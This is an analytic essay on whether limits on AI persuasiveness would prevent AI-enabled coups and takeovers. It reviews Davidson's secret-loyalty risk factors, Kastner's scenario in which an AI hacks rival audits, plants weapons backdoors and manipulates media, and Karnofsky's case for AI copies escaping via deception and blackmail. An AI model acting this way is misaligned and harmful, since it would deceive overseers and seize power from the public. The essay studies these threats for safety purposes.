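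Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez in *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans". He imagines one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest systems, so that about ten minds decide almost everything.

But before the world reaches that point, generals have to buy the machines and ministries have to install the software, and they can still refuse. A plotter can ask them to approve drones that save soldiers' lives, or software that clears a backlog of benefit claims, without asking them to support a coup. Most of these buyers would see no conflict with their own interests, so Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction doesn't cover them. A persuasion ceiling would therefore give little protection at this stage, and someone would have to check whom the machines will obey.

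### Three ways to control the machines

The first of three risk factors that Davidson and colleagues identify is an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leader. A head of state could order that the army's AI systems follow his commands even when they are illegal. If he did this openly, legislators, judges and engineers could object, and he would have to win over some of them. Even the most persuasive politician in history might fail. But he could also dismiss officials, appoint friendlier ones or classify the contract for the AI systems, which would depend more on his authority than on persuasion.

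The second is secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group rather than its stated users. Such a system would answer questions and write code like any other, but would favour that person or group when it mattered. The plotter needs hardly anyone's agreement, because almost nobody else knows about the plan. He does need access to the training process and a loyalty that testers can't detect. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* identifies company executives and senior technical staff as the people best placed to do this, because they have direct access to the training systems and to models that never refuse a request, and can get round security rules. Their own jobs will also be among the last that AI takes over. The other potential plotters are states with agents inside the companies.

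It is unclear how hard it would be to create a loyalty of this kind. Training a model to slant its answers in one company's favour is much easier than training one to pursue somebody's interests for years, through changing circumstances, without being detected. A plotter who managed only the easier task would still need a lot of human help.

The third is exclusive access to powerful AI. Senior people in an AI project or a government could keep for themselves superhuman abilities in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and use them to gain power until they could stage a coup. When Forethought summarises the domains that are critical for seizing power, it lists weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence as examples, but not persuasion.

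A persuasion ceiling would not weaken the plotter's weapons or hacking. Its effect on strategic planning is less clear, because a plan for a coup depends on guesses about what people will do. If the forecasting ceiling is real, an AI planner would make those guesses about as well as a good human staff, but it could compare many more plans and read far more intercepted messages. Machine soldiers would also reduce the guesswork, because a plotter who controls them knows in advance which units will obey.

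Exclusive access requires that few others have comparable AI. Davidson and colleagues consider concentration both between AI projects and within the leading ones. If three companies had equally good systems, or if hundreds of employees could use the best one freely, a plotter would have much less of an advantage. They therefore recommend that AI projects share their most advanced systems with several parties and audit those systems for secret loyalties, and that governments buy critical AI from several independent suppliers. These measures would make sense whether or not AI can persuade people better than humans can.

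### A chief executive's quiet takeover

Persuasion plays a much larger part in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), written by the mathematician Alex Kastner for the AI Futures Project. The story takes place in the world of *AI 2027*, except that OpenBrain has learned how to give its AIs the goals it intends. The danger now comes from the chief executive, who chooses those goals.

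Kastner also assumes that an AI's goals are hard to check, that one company has a commanding lead, and that its chief executive is hungry for power. Kastner acknowledges a tension here, since developers who can't tell what goals their AIs have can hardly be sure they instilled the ones they intended. Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, if no AI takeover happens first. These figures are guesses that cover every route a chief executive might take, so they don't measure how plausible Kastner's scenario is.

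In July 2027, OpenBrain's chief executive expects the government to nationalise his company or regulate it out of existence. He discusses a plan with a version of Agent-3 that never refuses requests and keeps no logs. In August he tells it to corrupt the training of the company's models, which requires access to certain databases and computing clusters and switching off some of the monitoring. He already holds many of the permissions and gets the rest from a few submissive employees by claiming to run a confidential inquiry into insider threats. The claim sounds plausible because the company has just caught Chinese spies. Copies of Agent-3 then retrain the models, and the next one, Agent-4, appears to follow the company's rules but serves him.

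This is the most important step, and it doesn't require an AI to persuade anyone. The chief executive lies to his subordinates about a security matter, which a boss with no unusual skill at deception could do. Kastner suggests that a company with better security would limit even the chief executive's access and require several people to authorise it. Such rules might well have stopped him.

The government then creates an Oversight Committee and takes away his special access. Some members consider seizing more power, but Agent-4, now superhumanly persuasive, talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. A gifted human adviser could probably do the same, since it is easier to scare hesitant people out of a plot than to recruit them into one. Any member who went ahead anyway would be giving orders to a system that secretly worked for someone else.

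Early in 2028 the chief executive, now helped by Agent-5, sets out to remove his American rivals. Agent-5 and the committee lobby the government to merge the country's AI computing power into one project, citing competition with China. The President agrees and uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. The rival chief executives are suspicious and have their own AIs audit Agent-5, which recognises the tests and hacks the equipment. Officials attribute the rivals' remaining doubts to envy.

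Persuasion at the level of the best humans is enough here, because human lobbyists ask for things like a merger on national security grounds, and Agent-5 passes the audit by hacking. If the lobbying failed, OpenBrain could use its higher revenue to outbid its rivals for new chips. Kastner also considers a version in which Agent-5 hacks the rival AIs and turns them to the chief executive's side, but is unsure whether that would work, because better AI might help defenders more than attackers.

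The later part of the story relies much more on influence. Agent-5 writes the chief executive's speeches and tells him what to post. It also advises other ambitious people, but it gives him and his allies better advice and quietly sabotages his rivals at important moments. It runs the algorithms of most social media sites, or writes their code, and promotes favourable stories about him. A personality cult forms around him. A politician with close ties to him wins the 2028 presidential election and makes him a special adviser. The chief executive replaces the other advisers one by one with his own people, until the President is a figurehead and Chinese diplomats negotiate with him first.

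If Agent-5 were only as good as the best human campaigners, the personality cult would be the least believable part of the scenario, because it depends on millions of people coming to admire a businessman in about a year. He could partly make up for the weaker persuasion by taking credit for new medicines and cheap goods. He may not need to choose the election's winner, because if every serious candidate relies on Agent-5 for advice, it will be able to influence whoever wins.

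Getting rid of the President's advisers does not require extraordinary persuasion. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives the example of an AI that tells a leader that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining him and shows him the evidence. Courtiers have long told such lies, though an AI could forge better evidence faster. According to the post, AIs probably would not need to persuade people of anything much crazier than this.

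Kastner describes another way for the chief executive to become president, inspired by Gerald Ford, who took office in 1974 without having been elected president or vice president. Agent-5 finds or invents a scandal that forces out the Vice President. The President, who is taking advice from Agent-5, nominates the chief executive as the replacement and is then removed. The plan needs only a few people to act, but Congress would have to confirm the nominee. Winning over several hundred politicians, many of them hostile, would be much harder if there were a limit on how persuasive AI can be.

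The Pentagon is wary of putting Agent-5 in charge of weapons, so it asks Agent-5 to design simpler AIs to control them. Agent-5 hides backdoors in the code, which the chief executive could probably use to stage a military coup, though in the story he never needs to.

### How far a subtle campaign can shift the odds

One sceptical commenter on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* observes that the CEO wins mainly because Agent-5 slightly sabotages his opponents and slightly biases the media, only as far as it can without anyone noticing. The commenter doubts that an AI weaker than Agent-5 at politics could change the CEO's odds by more than a Bayes factor of 10. They first thought Agent-5 was such an AI, but corrected this after another reader pointed out that *AI 2027* rates it "wildly superhuman" at politics.

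A Bayes factor measures how strongly evidence supports one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is. Multiplying the old odds by it gives the new odds. The commenter uses the term more loosely, to mean the number by which the manipulation multiplies the odds that the chief executive becomes dictator.

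Suppose his chance without any manipulation is 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. Multiplying the odds by 10 gives 10 to 999, a chance of about 1%. That is still far from likely, but a 1% chance of a dictator is serious, and the commenter says that even a factor of 10 is higher than they would like. The table repeats the calculation for other starting chances.

| Chance without manipulation | Odds | Chance after a factor of 10 | Chance after a factor of 100 |
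|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 1% | 9% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 9% | 50% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 53% | 92% |

The result depends as much on the chief executive's starting point as on the AI's skill. Kastner stresses in a reply that he begins with power and prestige, and is the kind of person who could rise this way with luck and political talent. If he had a 10% chance to begin with, multiplying his odds by 10 would make him slightly more likely than not to succeed. The objection in another reply is that a 10% chance of a takeover without secret loyalty would be alarming in itself, which would make this a very different story and the loyalty seem a distraction. This is slightly overstated, because in the story the loyalty also gets Agent-5 to cheat in the rivals' audit and plant the backdoors in the weapons, which improves his position well before the media campaign starts.

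The commenter gives two reasons for setting the limit so low. Many people are pushing hard to get other candidates into power, so overcoming them takes forceful action, which is hard to hide from the losers. The commenter also guesses that the AI's subtle measures would have about as much effect as TikTok could have had a few years ago, and doubts that TikTok could have put a much more pro-Beijing candidate in office. This comparison probably understates what Agent-5 can do, since TikTok was one app among many and did not write the candidates' speeches. But nobody has measured how much a platform could swing an election by altering its feeds, and the commenter admits to low confidence.

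The commenter is much less sceptical about far-superhuman persuasion, such as turning someone with less than a 1% chance of winning into the clear favourite, which would mean multiplying their odds by more than 99. If AI could do that, the commenter thinks Kastner's plot would probably succeed. On this view, the plausibility of the quiet takeover depends heavily on whether persuasion has a ceiling.

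In another reply, a commenter who seems to be the one Kastner calls Daniel, probably Kokotajlo, argues that persuasion at the level of the best humans would be enough. He says that a single humanoid robot would have to be vastly superhuman at fighting to defeat the American army, but a million merely expert robots could probably do it, and Agent-5 is a collective of millions. The analogy only partly fits. A second robot can destroy a second tank, but someone who has already rejected one excellent argument may not be moved by a thousand more. Large numbers help the AI reach many people and give each of them close attention, but they help much less against one determined opponent.

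Kastner imagined an Agent-5 that was superhuman at politics, but tentatively thinks an AI with the political skill of the best humans would have "a big shot" at success if it also knew what everyone involved wanted and could coordinate its influence on all of them. An AI would keep both advantages even if there were a limit to how persuasive it could be, because it can learn what people want by reading their messages and can coordinate its copies, which all work for the same master.

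Plenty of research concerns nudging large groups of people, but another commenter sees no evidence that AIs can get particular individuals to do particular things, except perhaps by working out their secrets and blackmailing them. The quiet takeover requires both swaying the public, for the personality cult, and controlling individuals such as the President and the committee members. Blackmail would provide some of that control without superhuman charm, although a victim who went to the police could expose the whole plot.

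Agent-5 might also get its way by deliberately doing bad research. One reader suggests that an AI inside a company could bias its experiments so that the results favoured the decision it wanted. The managers would think they were following the evidence, and the AI would need no special skill in conversation.

Kastner reports that an earlier draft used a military coup instead of this gradual rise. It was changed because a superintelligence able to control robots well enough to overpower the human military could probably also do something subtler. This assumes that an AI brilliant at one thing will also be brilliant at politics, which believers in a persuasion ceiling deny. If they are right, Agent-5 could be far-superhuman at robotics but only top-human at politics, and the chief executive would have good reason to attempt a coup instead. A coup would be harder to disguise. Kastner expects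 turmoil and resistance even with a superintelligence helping the plotter, and thinks Agent-5 would first have to concoct a constitutional crisis to justify the coup.

### Which power grabs survive a persuasion ceiling

Wiblin and Davidson discuss three routes to power, and a ceiling would affect each of them differently.

In a military coup, the plotter turns existing armed forces against the government. Of the routes to power, this one would depend least on superhuman persuasion, provided that machines do enough of the fighting and the plotter secretly controls them. He would then not have to persuade an army to commit treason. He would still have to deal with the remaining human units and with foreign governments, whose reactions top human forecasters would often get wrong.

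In the second route, a private group builds armed forces. It must raise money, build factories and keep the state from stepping in while it is still weak. The group could claim that its robots were for civilian use, a lie that a competent human fraudster could tell, and officials might hesitate to close factories the economy had come to depend on. But the lie has to hold for as long as the factories take to build. Better persuasion would help the group maintain it, so a ceiling on persuasion would hinder this route more than it would hinder a coup by people who already command the weapons.

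In the third scenario, an elected leader uses AI to dismantle the checks on his power. He already holds office, and he can replace officials who refuse his orders with AI systems that carry them out. Elected leaders have dismantled such checks without AI, so superhuman persuasion isn't necessary. It would speed up the process, and it might decide the outcome if the leader still has to win one more fair election.

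A ceiling on AI persuasion would do most to stop plotters who have little besides their persuasiveness. A fringe politician would stay on the fringe even with a very good chatbot. A chief executive who relied entirely on his popularity, without loyal machines or hidden access to weapons, would face the odds in the first row of the table. A plotter who needed hostile soldiers or judges to change sides on the day of the coup would probably fail too.

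How much persuasion a takeover needs also depends on who is plotting and against whom. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog asks for versions of the scenario with the American president in place of the chief executive, and with two or three companies of roughly equal ability. A president already commands the army and needs fewer people's consent. Equal rivals make the chief executive's task harder, because he has to get the government to shut down companies it could use instead of his, and their AIs are good enough to expose his AIs.

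Extending control to the whole world would require neutralising China's AI project and its nuclear weapons. Kastner suggests that hard-to-detect drones, missile defences and cyberattacks could do this, and that Agent-5 might also stir up a mass movement against the Chinese Communist Party. Only the mass movement depends on persuasion, and it would probably take far-superhuman skill, because the party controls the media and would try to stop it.

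Even a plotter who needs nobody's consent has to trust the AI he uses. Kastner points out that an AI loyal to the chief executive would look the same from outside as one that is using him until it can turn on him. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempts such a coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power, because the plotter must rely on the AI and can't easily use people to control it. The people he no longer has to persuade might have noticed that the AI was not loyal to him. Kastner hopes that this risk will deter would-be dictators, but it would deter only those who doubt that their engineers have made the AI loyal, and the chief executive in the story has no such doubts.

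## Arguments from numbers, speed and money

Kastner's chief executive didn't need most people's consent because machines did the work for him. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks AI systems acting for themselves could also defeat humanity without it, even if none of them were cleverer or more charming than a talented human. In his 2022 Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he accepts that a superintelligent AI might manipulate people or invent overwhelming weapons, but sets both possibilities aside. By defeat he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone.

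### Karnofsky's argument

The argument breaks down into six premises:

1. AI systems want to overthrow humanity and cooperate with one another to do it.
2. A company builds an AI system that can do anything a person working remotely at a computer can do.
3. Training the system takes far more computing power than running it, so the company can run an enormous number of copies.
4. The copies earn money and find ways to use computers more efficiently, which makes room for more copies.
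5. They get hold of property and servers that humans can't shut down.
6. From there they build, steal or disable enough weapons to defeat everyone else.

No step requires an AI to be more persuasive than the best humans. People matter most in the fifth premise, where the AI systems need somebody to rent servers or buy land for them. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky expects them to recruit helpers through deception, blackmail or honest promises, such as better treatment once AI is in charge. They might also exploit security holes in their own company's servers and work for themselves there while appearing to staff to be busy with company projects. If they already operated a country's military drones, they could defend territory or offer a government a deal. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who want to bring down civilisation and can reach it only through the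 internet.

Karnofsky assumes the first premise for the sake of argument. One objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so their systems will hold one another in check. He replies that this doesn't help if the systems would rather cooperate with each other than with people. A reader who expects rival systems to inform on one another can therefore accept the other five premises and still reject the conclusion.

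He expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. Before a revolution, discontented people mostly avoid hopeless attacks, then move quickly once they see a chance of winning together. AI systems that waited in the same way would behave well most of the time, and occasionally catching one stealing or lying would not make the world give up AI.

In his view, running only a few copies would not make people safe either, because plenty of computers would then be available for an AI to spread to. The researcher Carl Shulman describes this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that hacked into enough servers could copy itself, recruit a few people and rent more machines in their names. From outside, this might look like a small firm trading shares.

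### How many copies

The third premise rests on a calculation. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Karnofsky supposes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ operations and that one copy uses 10¹⁴ operations per second. The number of copies that the same computing power could run for a year is

training operations ÷ (operations per second per copy × 31.6 million seconds)

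This comes to about 300 million workers. Karnofsky points out that this would be over 1,000 times the staff of Google and over 100 times the American armed forces, including reserves. It would still be only 5–10% of the world's working-age population, so the fourth premise is needed to conclude that AI systems would outnumber people.

Karnofsky adapts both inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra that uses comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power future AI will need. His figure for the computing power needed to run the AI is a tenth of the report's central estimate. His training figure is about ten times the report's central estimate of how much computing power would be available in 2036. He adds that the report's central assumptions would give even more copies, because they describe a system that arrives later and takes more computing power to train.

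Recent training runs have been much smaller. One published estimate for a recent run is 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 1/2,000 of Karnofsky's figure. At 10¹⁴ operations per second per copy, that would be enough to run about 160,000 copies for a year, roughly the workforce of one very large company. The table repeats this calculation and adds two training runs from *AI 2027*.

| Training run | Operations | Copies for a year at 10¹³ per second each | At 10¹⁴ | At 10¹⁵ |
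|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 63,000 | 6,300 | 630 |
| Recent run, published estimate | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 million | 160,000 | 16,000 |
| Agent-1, fictional | 4 × 10²⁷ | 13 million | 1.3 million | 130,000 |
| Karnofsky's human-level system | 10³⁰ | 3.2 billion | 320 million | 32 million |

The results range from 630 to 3.2 billion copies. Nobody knows how many operations per second a program would need to match a person at every kind of office work, so there is no strong reason to prefer any one column. The rows are not forecasts either, since GPT-4 could not do everything a remote worker does. If human-level AI turns out to need less training than Karnofsky assumed, its first developer would start with fewer copies, but the technology would arrive sooner and more companies could afford to train their own.

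The number of copies also depends on how the company uses its computing power. The computing power that runs 160,000 copies for a year could run 640,000 for three months. If a copy that thinks 50 times faster uses 50 times the computing power, the company could run only 3,200 of them for a year. A company may also own far more computing power than one training run used. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of Agent-3 on 6% of its computing power, so it could run about four million if it used all of its computing power for them.

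A population of 160,000 can't rival humanity in the way that 300 million might, but *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, suggests that he doesn't need the larger number. The reply doubts that people would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers who appeared within about a year, or that such workers would be useful in most of the economy, but it still finds his conclusion about a takeover plausible. Some tasks need only thousands of copies. In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies searching at once find weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. Hacking suits copying well because only one copy has to succeed.

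### Where more copies stop helping

In Karnofsky's fourth premise, the copies do research that makes AI cheaper to run. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, puts figures on this kind of research. By September 2027, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 that think about 50 times faster than humans and together do as much thinking as 15 million people. They make algorithmic research about 50 times faster than it would be without AI. If OpenBrain started with 3,000 human staff, it would be using 5,000 times as much labour to do research 50 times faster, and much of the extra labour would be wasted.

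The scenario attributes the gap to experiments. Researchers have to test each idea by training models, which takes computing power however quickly they think. In June, OpenBrain uses 25% of its computing power for experiments, about four times what it uses to run the copies that design them. Better algorithms also account for only about half of AI progress. The rest comes from adding computing power, which the copies don't speed up. Making algorithmic research ten times faster therefore makes overall progress only about five times faster.

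Even a very large speed-up might not last. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a field in which human researchers would reach hard limits after five to ten more years. Researchers working 100 times faster would reach the same limits and stall in 18 to 37 days.

The same figures also cast doubt on whether ordinary skill is enough. In March 2027, OpenBrain's 200,000 copies of Agent-3, running at 30 times human speed, make algorithmic research only four times faster. Between March and September, the number of copies grows by half and their speed by two-thirds, while the research speedup rises from 4 times to 50 times. Most of this increase comes from better judgement. Agent-3 is a superb programmer but is weak at choosing what to try, whereas each copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. If these estimates are roughly right, an explosion in AI research requires superhuman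 research skill but not superhuman persuasion.

Research on physical things is slower because it has to wait for physical work. A new weapon needs materials, precise machines, prototypes and tests. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from initial design to large-scale production, and a modern chip factory takes years to build. The number of scientific papers published each year has also grown greatly since the 1950s without an obvious matching acceleration in progress. Some delays come from meetings, budgets and people waiting for one another. AI workers could shorten these delays, but no one knows by how much.

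Persuasion matters more if physical research is slow. An AI system that needs five years to build its factories and weapons must keep people cooperating, or at least unaware, for that whole time, while one that could do it in a month would hardly need people's cooperation.

### Paying, threatening and persuading

An AI system that can't yet build what it wants can pay people to build it. Earning the money is the easiest step to imagine, since the copies are assumed to be capable of skilled remote work. Karnofsky suggests they could earn it through research and financial trading. If each of 160,000 copies earned $100,000 a year, they would take in $16 billion a year before paying for their computers. At the same wage, 300 million copies would earn $30 trillion, roughly the annual output of the United States. This second figure can't be taken literally, because so many new workers would drive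 down their own wages. In both cases, the income would belong to the company that runs the copies unless the copies stole it or secretly worked for themselves.

A limit on how persuasive an AI can be would do little to limit what it could buy. Persuasion changes what someone believes or wants, while payment and threats change what will happen to them if they agree or refuse. A clerk may copy a file for $50,000 even if she dislikes the buyer and doubts everything else he says, as long as she believes the money will arrive.

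Money has its own problem, which is that people who turn down a crooked offer may report it. Suppose each approach to a stranger succeeds with probability *a*, leads to a report with probability *r*, and otherwise comes to nothing. The chance of finding a helper before anyone reports the offer is

*a* ÷ (*a* + *r*)

If one person in a thousand accepts an AI's offer and one in a hundred reports it, the chance that someone accepts before anyone reports it is about 9%. Extra copies of the AI would get to the first acceptance or report sooner, but they wouldn't improve the chance, which depends only on the two rates. A bigger bribe or a more persuasive approach could raise the acceptance rate, and five times as many acceptances would lift the chance to 33%. Making the job look innocent would help more. If only one person in ten thousand reported it, the chance would be 91% with no improvement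 in persuasion.

These probabilities are invented, and one report may do the plot little harm, since the police can't follow up every complaint about a strange offer online. But the numbers show why a plot is much easier if it needs a few unwitting helpers rather than knowing accomplices. An AI that needs a warehouse, for example, can hire an agent to rent one.

Threats are riskier because the victim has a motive to find out who made them. Karnofsky thinks AI systems might threaten a few key people, such as political leaders or the chief executives of companies that run many AIs.

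Governments are harder to bribe than individuals, but they can become economically dependent, which gives others leverage over them, often without any plan. In *AI 2027*, after OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the government, an official drafts a memo that includes the option of nationalising the company. Technology executives warn the President that this would destroy what makes the company valuable, and he settles for stricter security requirements. When OpenBrain becomes deeply unpopular a few months later, the White House points to a booming stock market. This protection benefits OpenBrain at first, and it also furthers whatever goals its AI systems have, as long as nobody can separate those goals from the company's interests.

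Karnofsky describes a later stage, in which the rest of the economy may run on the same AI systems by the time people notice some of them helping a hostile headquarters. Officials could shut down the disloyal systems they found, but would then struggle to use the servers and robots those systems operated. The headquarters might also have enough weapons to deter an attack, as many small countries do today.

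### Who can refuse access

Kapoor and Narayanan would object earlier in the argument. They distinguish an AI system's capabilities from its power, and they think power depends on access that institutions can withhold. A bank can refuse to open an account, a cloud company can turn away a customer, and a ministry can keep a program out of its offices. This objection is broader than the persuasion ceiling because it applies to money and copies as much as to words. An AI can't spend money it can't transfer, and copies can't run without servers.

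Governments freeze assets and seize property, and sanctions hurt even states with armies. An AI with its own headquarters would face the same treatment if governments recognised it. Karnofsky replies in Cold Takes that they might not, because he expects the headquarters to belong officially to human allies. He also notes that customers usually don't have to appear in person to rent servers. Human criminals already hide behind front companies. Banks catch some of them, which suggests that withholding access would slow an escaped AI but not reliably stop it.

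The objection is weaker when the AI hasn't escaped. Karnofsky expects companies to create huge numbers of AI systems and use them throughout the economy because it is profitable. Their owners would give these systems access to accounts, servers and machinery. Institutions could still refuse, but they would lose something each time, and a competitor might not refuse. Their decision depends on whether they have a reason to be suspicious, so an AI that does good work and hides its aims may never need to argue for access.

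### When the defenders have AI too

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raises another objection to arguments from numbers in *My response to AI 2027*. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to protect people by putting air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors in their buildings.

Buterin estimates how much defences could slow an engineered epidemic. Better air would cut transmission fourfold, prompt warnings to infected people would cut it threefold, and a stronger immune response would cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these make a factor of 18, and he gives a rough range of 10 to 20. He thinks this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune, so a factor of 18 would barely be enough and a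 factor of 10 would not. But Buterin's argument doesn't require a perfect defence, because he thinks an AI that was already powerful and had a lot to lose would be deterred by even a good chance that its attack would partly fail.

He is similarly optimistic about hacking. An attacker with exclusive use of a superhuman bug finder would have an advantage for a while, but if developers had the same tool, they would find the bugs before releasing their software. He adds that if 100 million superintelligent copies can't write secure code, the scenario has overstated what superintelligence can do. This is a good reply to anyone who expects superintelligence to help only attackers, but it doesn't cover the years in which old software is still in use.

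Buterin lists three conditions for his defences to work. Some of the forces that provide physical security must be independent of the hostile AI, the AI must be unable to hack all their defences at once, and it must not control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to mount a defence. Persuasion matters most in the third condition, because an AI that convinced people they had nothing to fear could win without defeating any of their defences.

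He proposes giving people their own AI assistants, so that a superhuman persuader would face a person helped by a slightly weaker AI. He admits that getting everyone to use one within a few years would be very difficult. But if everything important happens within one election cycle, it may be enough to protect politicians, civil servants and key people in companies, many of whom already consult several AI systems.

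Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answers that the defenders may have no loyal AI. In the race ending, nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone, and the leading AI has the means to obstruct anyone who tries. He also thinks a six-month lead would probably be decisive during very rapid progress. He would feel better if several American companies were within three months of the lead, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months.

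Tom Davidson, who worked on the coup scenarios, disagrees in the discussion below Kokotajlo's post. He argues that robots and factories would take years to spread, so a defender six months behind should still have time. This disagreement comes from the bottlenecks described above. A six-month lead in software could be worth many years of research, but some steps in building factories, such as waiting for concrete to set, take both sides equally long. Davidson's argument is stronger if the hostile AI needs factories, while Kokotajlo's is stronger if it can win by hacking, or by persuading officials to let it merge or close its rivals.

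Davidson also doubts that a hostile AI could quietly leave out the defences that would stop it. A company could ask both its AI and human experts for the fifty most promising defensive projects, and it would have grounds for suspicion if the experts came up with an excellent idea that the AI had missed. Kokotajlo thinks the AI would get away with such omissions. He says OpenAI could do far more to prevent a concentration of power, but it faces little pressure because the public can't agree on which omissions are suspicious. An AI's managers might be just as divided over its choice of projects.

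Lukas Finnveden, another of the coup researchers, adds that several hostile AIs might cooperate to overthrow humanity and share what they gain. One reader replies that an AI might prefer to side with humans if they offered it a larger share than the other AIs would. Another points out that people would have no way to enforce such a bargain. These disagreements are about whether at least one capable system is on the human side, not about how persuasive AI is.

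A persuasion ceiling would still help Buterin's case, because an AI would find it harder to talk a worried public out of defending itself. But it would not prevent ordinary neglect, since societies often fail to prepare for dangers even when no one is persuading them not to. In the same discussion, Yudkowsky asks why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of the delusions that chatbots sometimes encourage.

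### What a modest edge in persuasion adds

Even if a takeover or power grab relies mainly on numbers, money and access, better persuasion might make the remaining steps easier. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* makes a narrower claim than its title suggests. It argues only that a powerful AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", not that it could convince them that 1 + 1 = 3.

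In its story of the politician turned against his adviser, the AI earns the politician's trust before it lies to him. It warns him about an infrastructure bill, and he ignores the warning. His state then spends $40 million on emergency repairs, his popularity collapses, and the AI spends hours helping him recover. After that he listens. When the AI later lies about the adviser, the lie looks like its earlier good advice. The politician asks for the evidence on the other side, and the AI shows him the weakest arguments it can find. His staff and the think tanks he reads use the same AI, so several sources seem to agree. The AI may not need to lie, because it can choose which true facts to show him.

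A sceptical reader comments that human technical advisers are often biased too, and that democracies have survived them. He thinks the post describes a temptation to defer to a highly competent AI, and that persuasion is the wrong word for it. The post's author replies that the AI may not need to be that good at persuasion, because its influence comes mostly from earned trust and control of information. The sceptic is right that persuasion is the wrong word, but this makes the danger harder to dismiss. By the removal test, the politician's mistake needs no more than top-human persuasion, so a ceiling on AI persuasion at that level wouldn't prevent it.

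Unlike such an AI, human advisers compete with one another and leave most of the thinking to the person they advise. If every minister relied on copies of one system, the same bias could influence them all at once. The post suggests keeping the copies from sharing memory across a government and using rival systems to check one another's claims.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes an AI that backs many ambitious people at once and puts more effort into those who make progress, as an investor does with start-ups. The opposing view is that power is something like an efficient market, in which rivals notice when someone is gaining influence by an unusual method and adapt. Backing many candidates would spread the AI's risk, but it would also mean that more people could report the AI. An AI that relied on a human front man would depend on him for his followers' loyalty.

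The same post describes a more direct route, in which the AI persuades the head of an AI company. He already expects AI to turn out well and may be fond of a system he helped create. Because he wants to trust his own product, persuading him would be much easier than winning over an opponent. Convincing him alone would give the AI access to software that runs almost everywhere.

One commenter suggests that superhuman persuasion may arrive late because evolution has probably refined human persuasion far more than human mathematics, leaving AI less room to improve on it. Human reproductive success has long depended on persuading other people. This counts against the AI Futures argument that natural selection had no reason to bring our abilities near the maximum. The AI Futures argument is strongest for forecasting and much weaker for persuasion, which people have practised on each other for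 as long as they have had language. The commenter's point doesn't show that human persuasion is close to the maximum, though, since the commenter concedes that language models are already somewhat persuasive.

In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), published five years before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo took a more cautious view. He expected persuasion technology and defences against it to improve gradually together, so the balance would shift only a little. He worried that even a slight decline in how well societies reason together would make them worse at noticing other dangers, including those from AI. He imagined political groups using such tools on their own members to keep them loyal. He also argued that a tool that made requests 30% more likely to succeed would matter a great deal.

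How much superhuman persuasion would matter depends on how many requests have to succeed. The vice-presidential plot in Kastner's story needs several people in a row to agree. If a plan needs five such agreements and each has a 50% chance, it works about 3% of the time. Raising each chance by 30%, to 65%, brings that to nearly 12%. An AI looking for someone to rent it a server needs only one person to agree. If it asks ten people and each has a 10% chance of agreeing, it already succeeds 65% of the time, and raising each chance by 30%, to 13%, brings that to 75%.

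## Historical seizures of power as evidence

The success rates in that example were invented, but real ones exist for coups. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted open, illegal attempts by soldiers or other state insiders to remove the leader. They counted an attempt as successful if the plotters held power for at least seven days. Of the 457 attempts they found in 94 countries, 227 (49.7%) succeeded. A later version of the dataset, running to 2023, has almost the same share, with 245 successes in 491 attempts. The figures will change again, because Powell and Thyne have tentatively added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced substantial revisions.

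Winning half the time is remarkably good for a crime that can end in execution. Part of the reason is that the dataset leaves out plots that never came into the open, and plotters choose when to act. Suppose a plotter would gain *B* from success and lose *C* from failure, and success has probability *p*. The attempt is worth making only if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

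A plotter needs a better than even chance of success if failure would be as bad for him as success would be good, and a better than 75% chance if failure would be three times as bad. The 49.7% success rate therefore comes from people who mostly thought they had a good chance, and the average officer who dreams of a coup would succeed much less often.

It also suggests that plotters judge their chances poorly, or that some act from desperation, as Idi Amin did in Uganda in 1971 when the president was trying to take away his command. If half of all attempts had an 80% chance of success and half had 20%, the overall rate would be 50%. An adviser who could tell them apart could raise the rate to 80% by advising against the weaker ones, without anybody becoming more persuasive. A ceiling on forecasting accuracy would limit how well an AI adviser could do this, though the AI might still judge the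 odds better than a frightened plotter.

Africa and the Americas account for 68% of the attempts up to 2010, and Europe for under 3%. The record is therefore weak evidence about rich democracies, where most scenarios about AI companies are set.

### Making officers believe it is over

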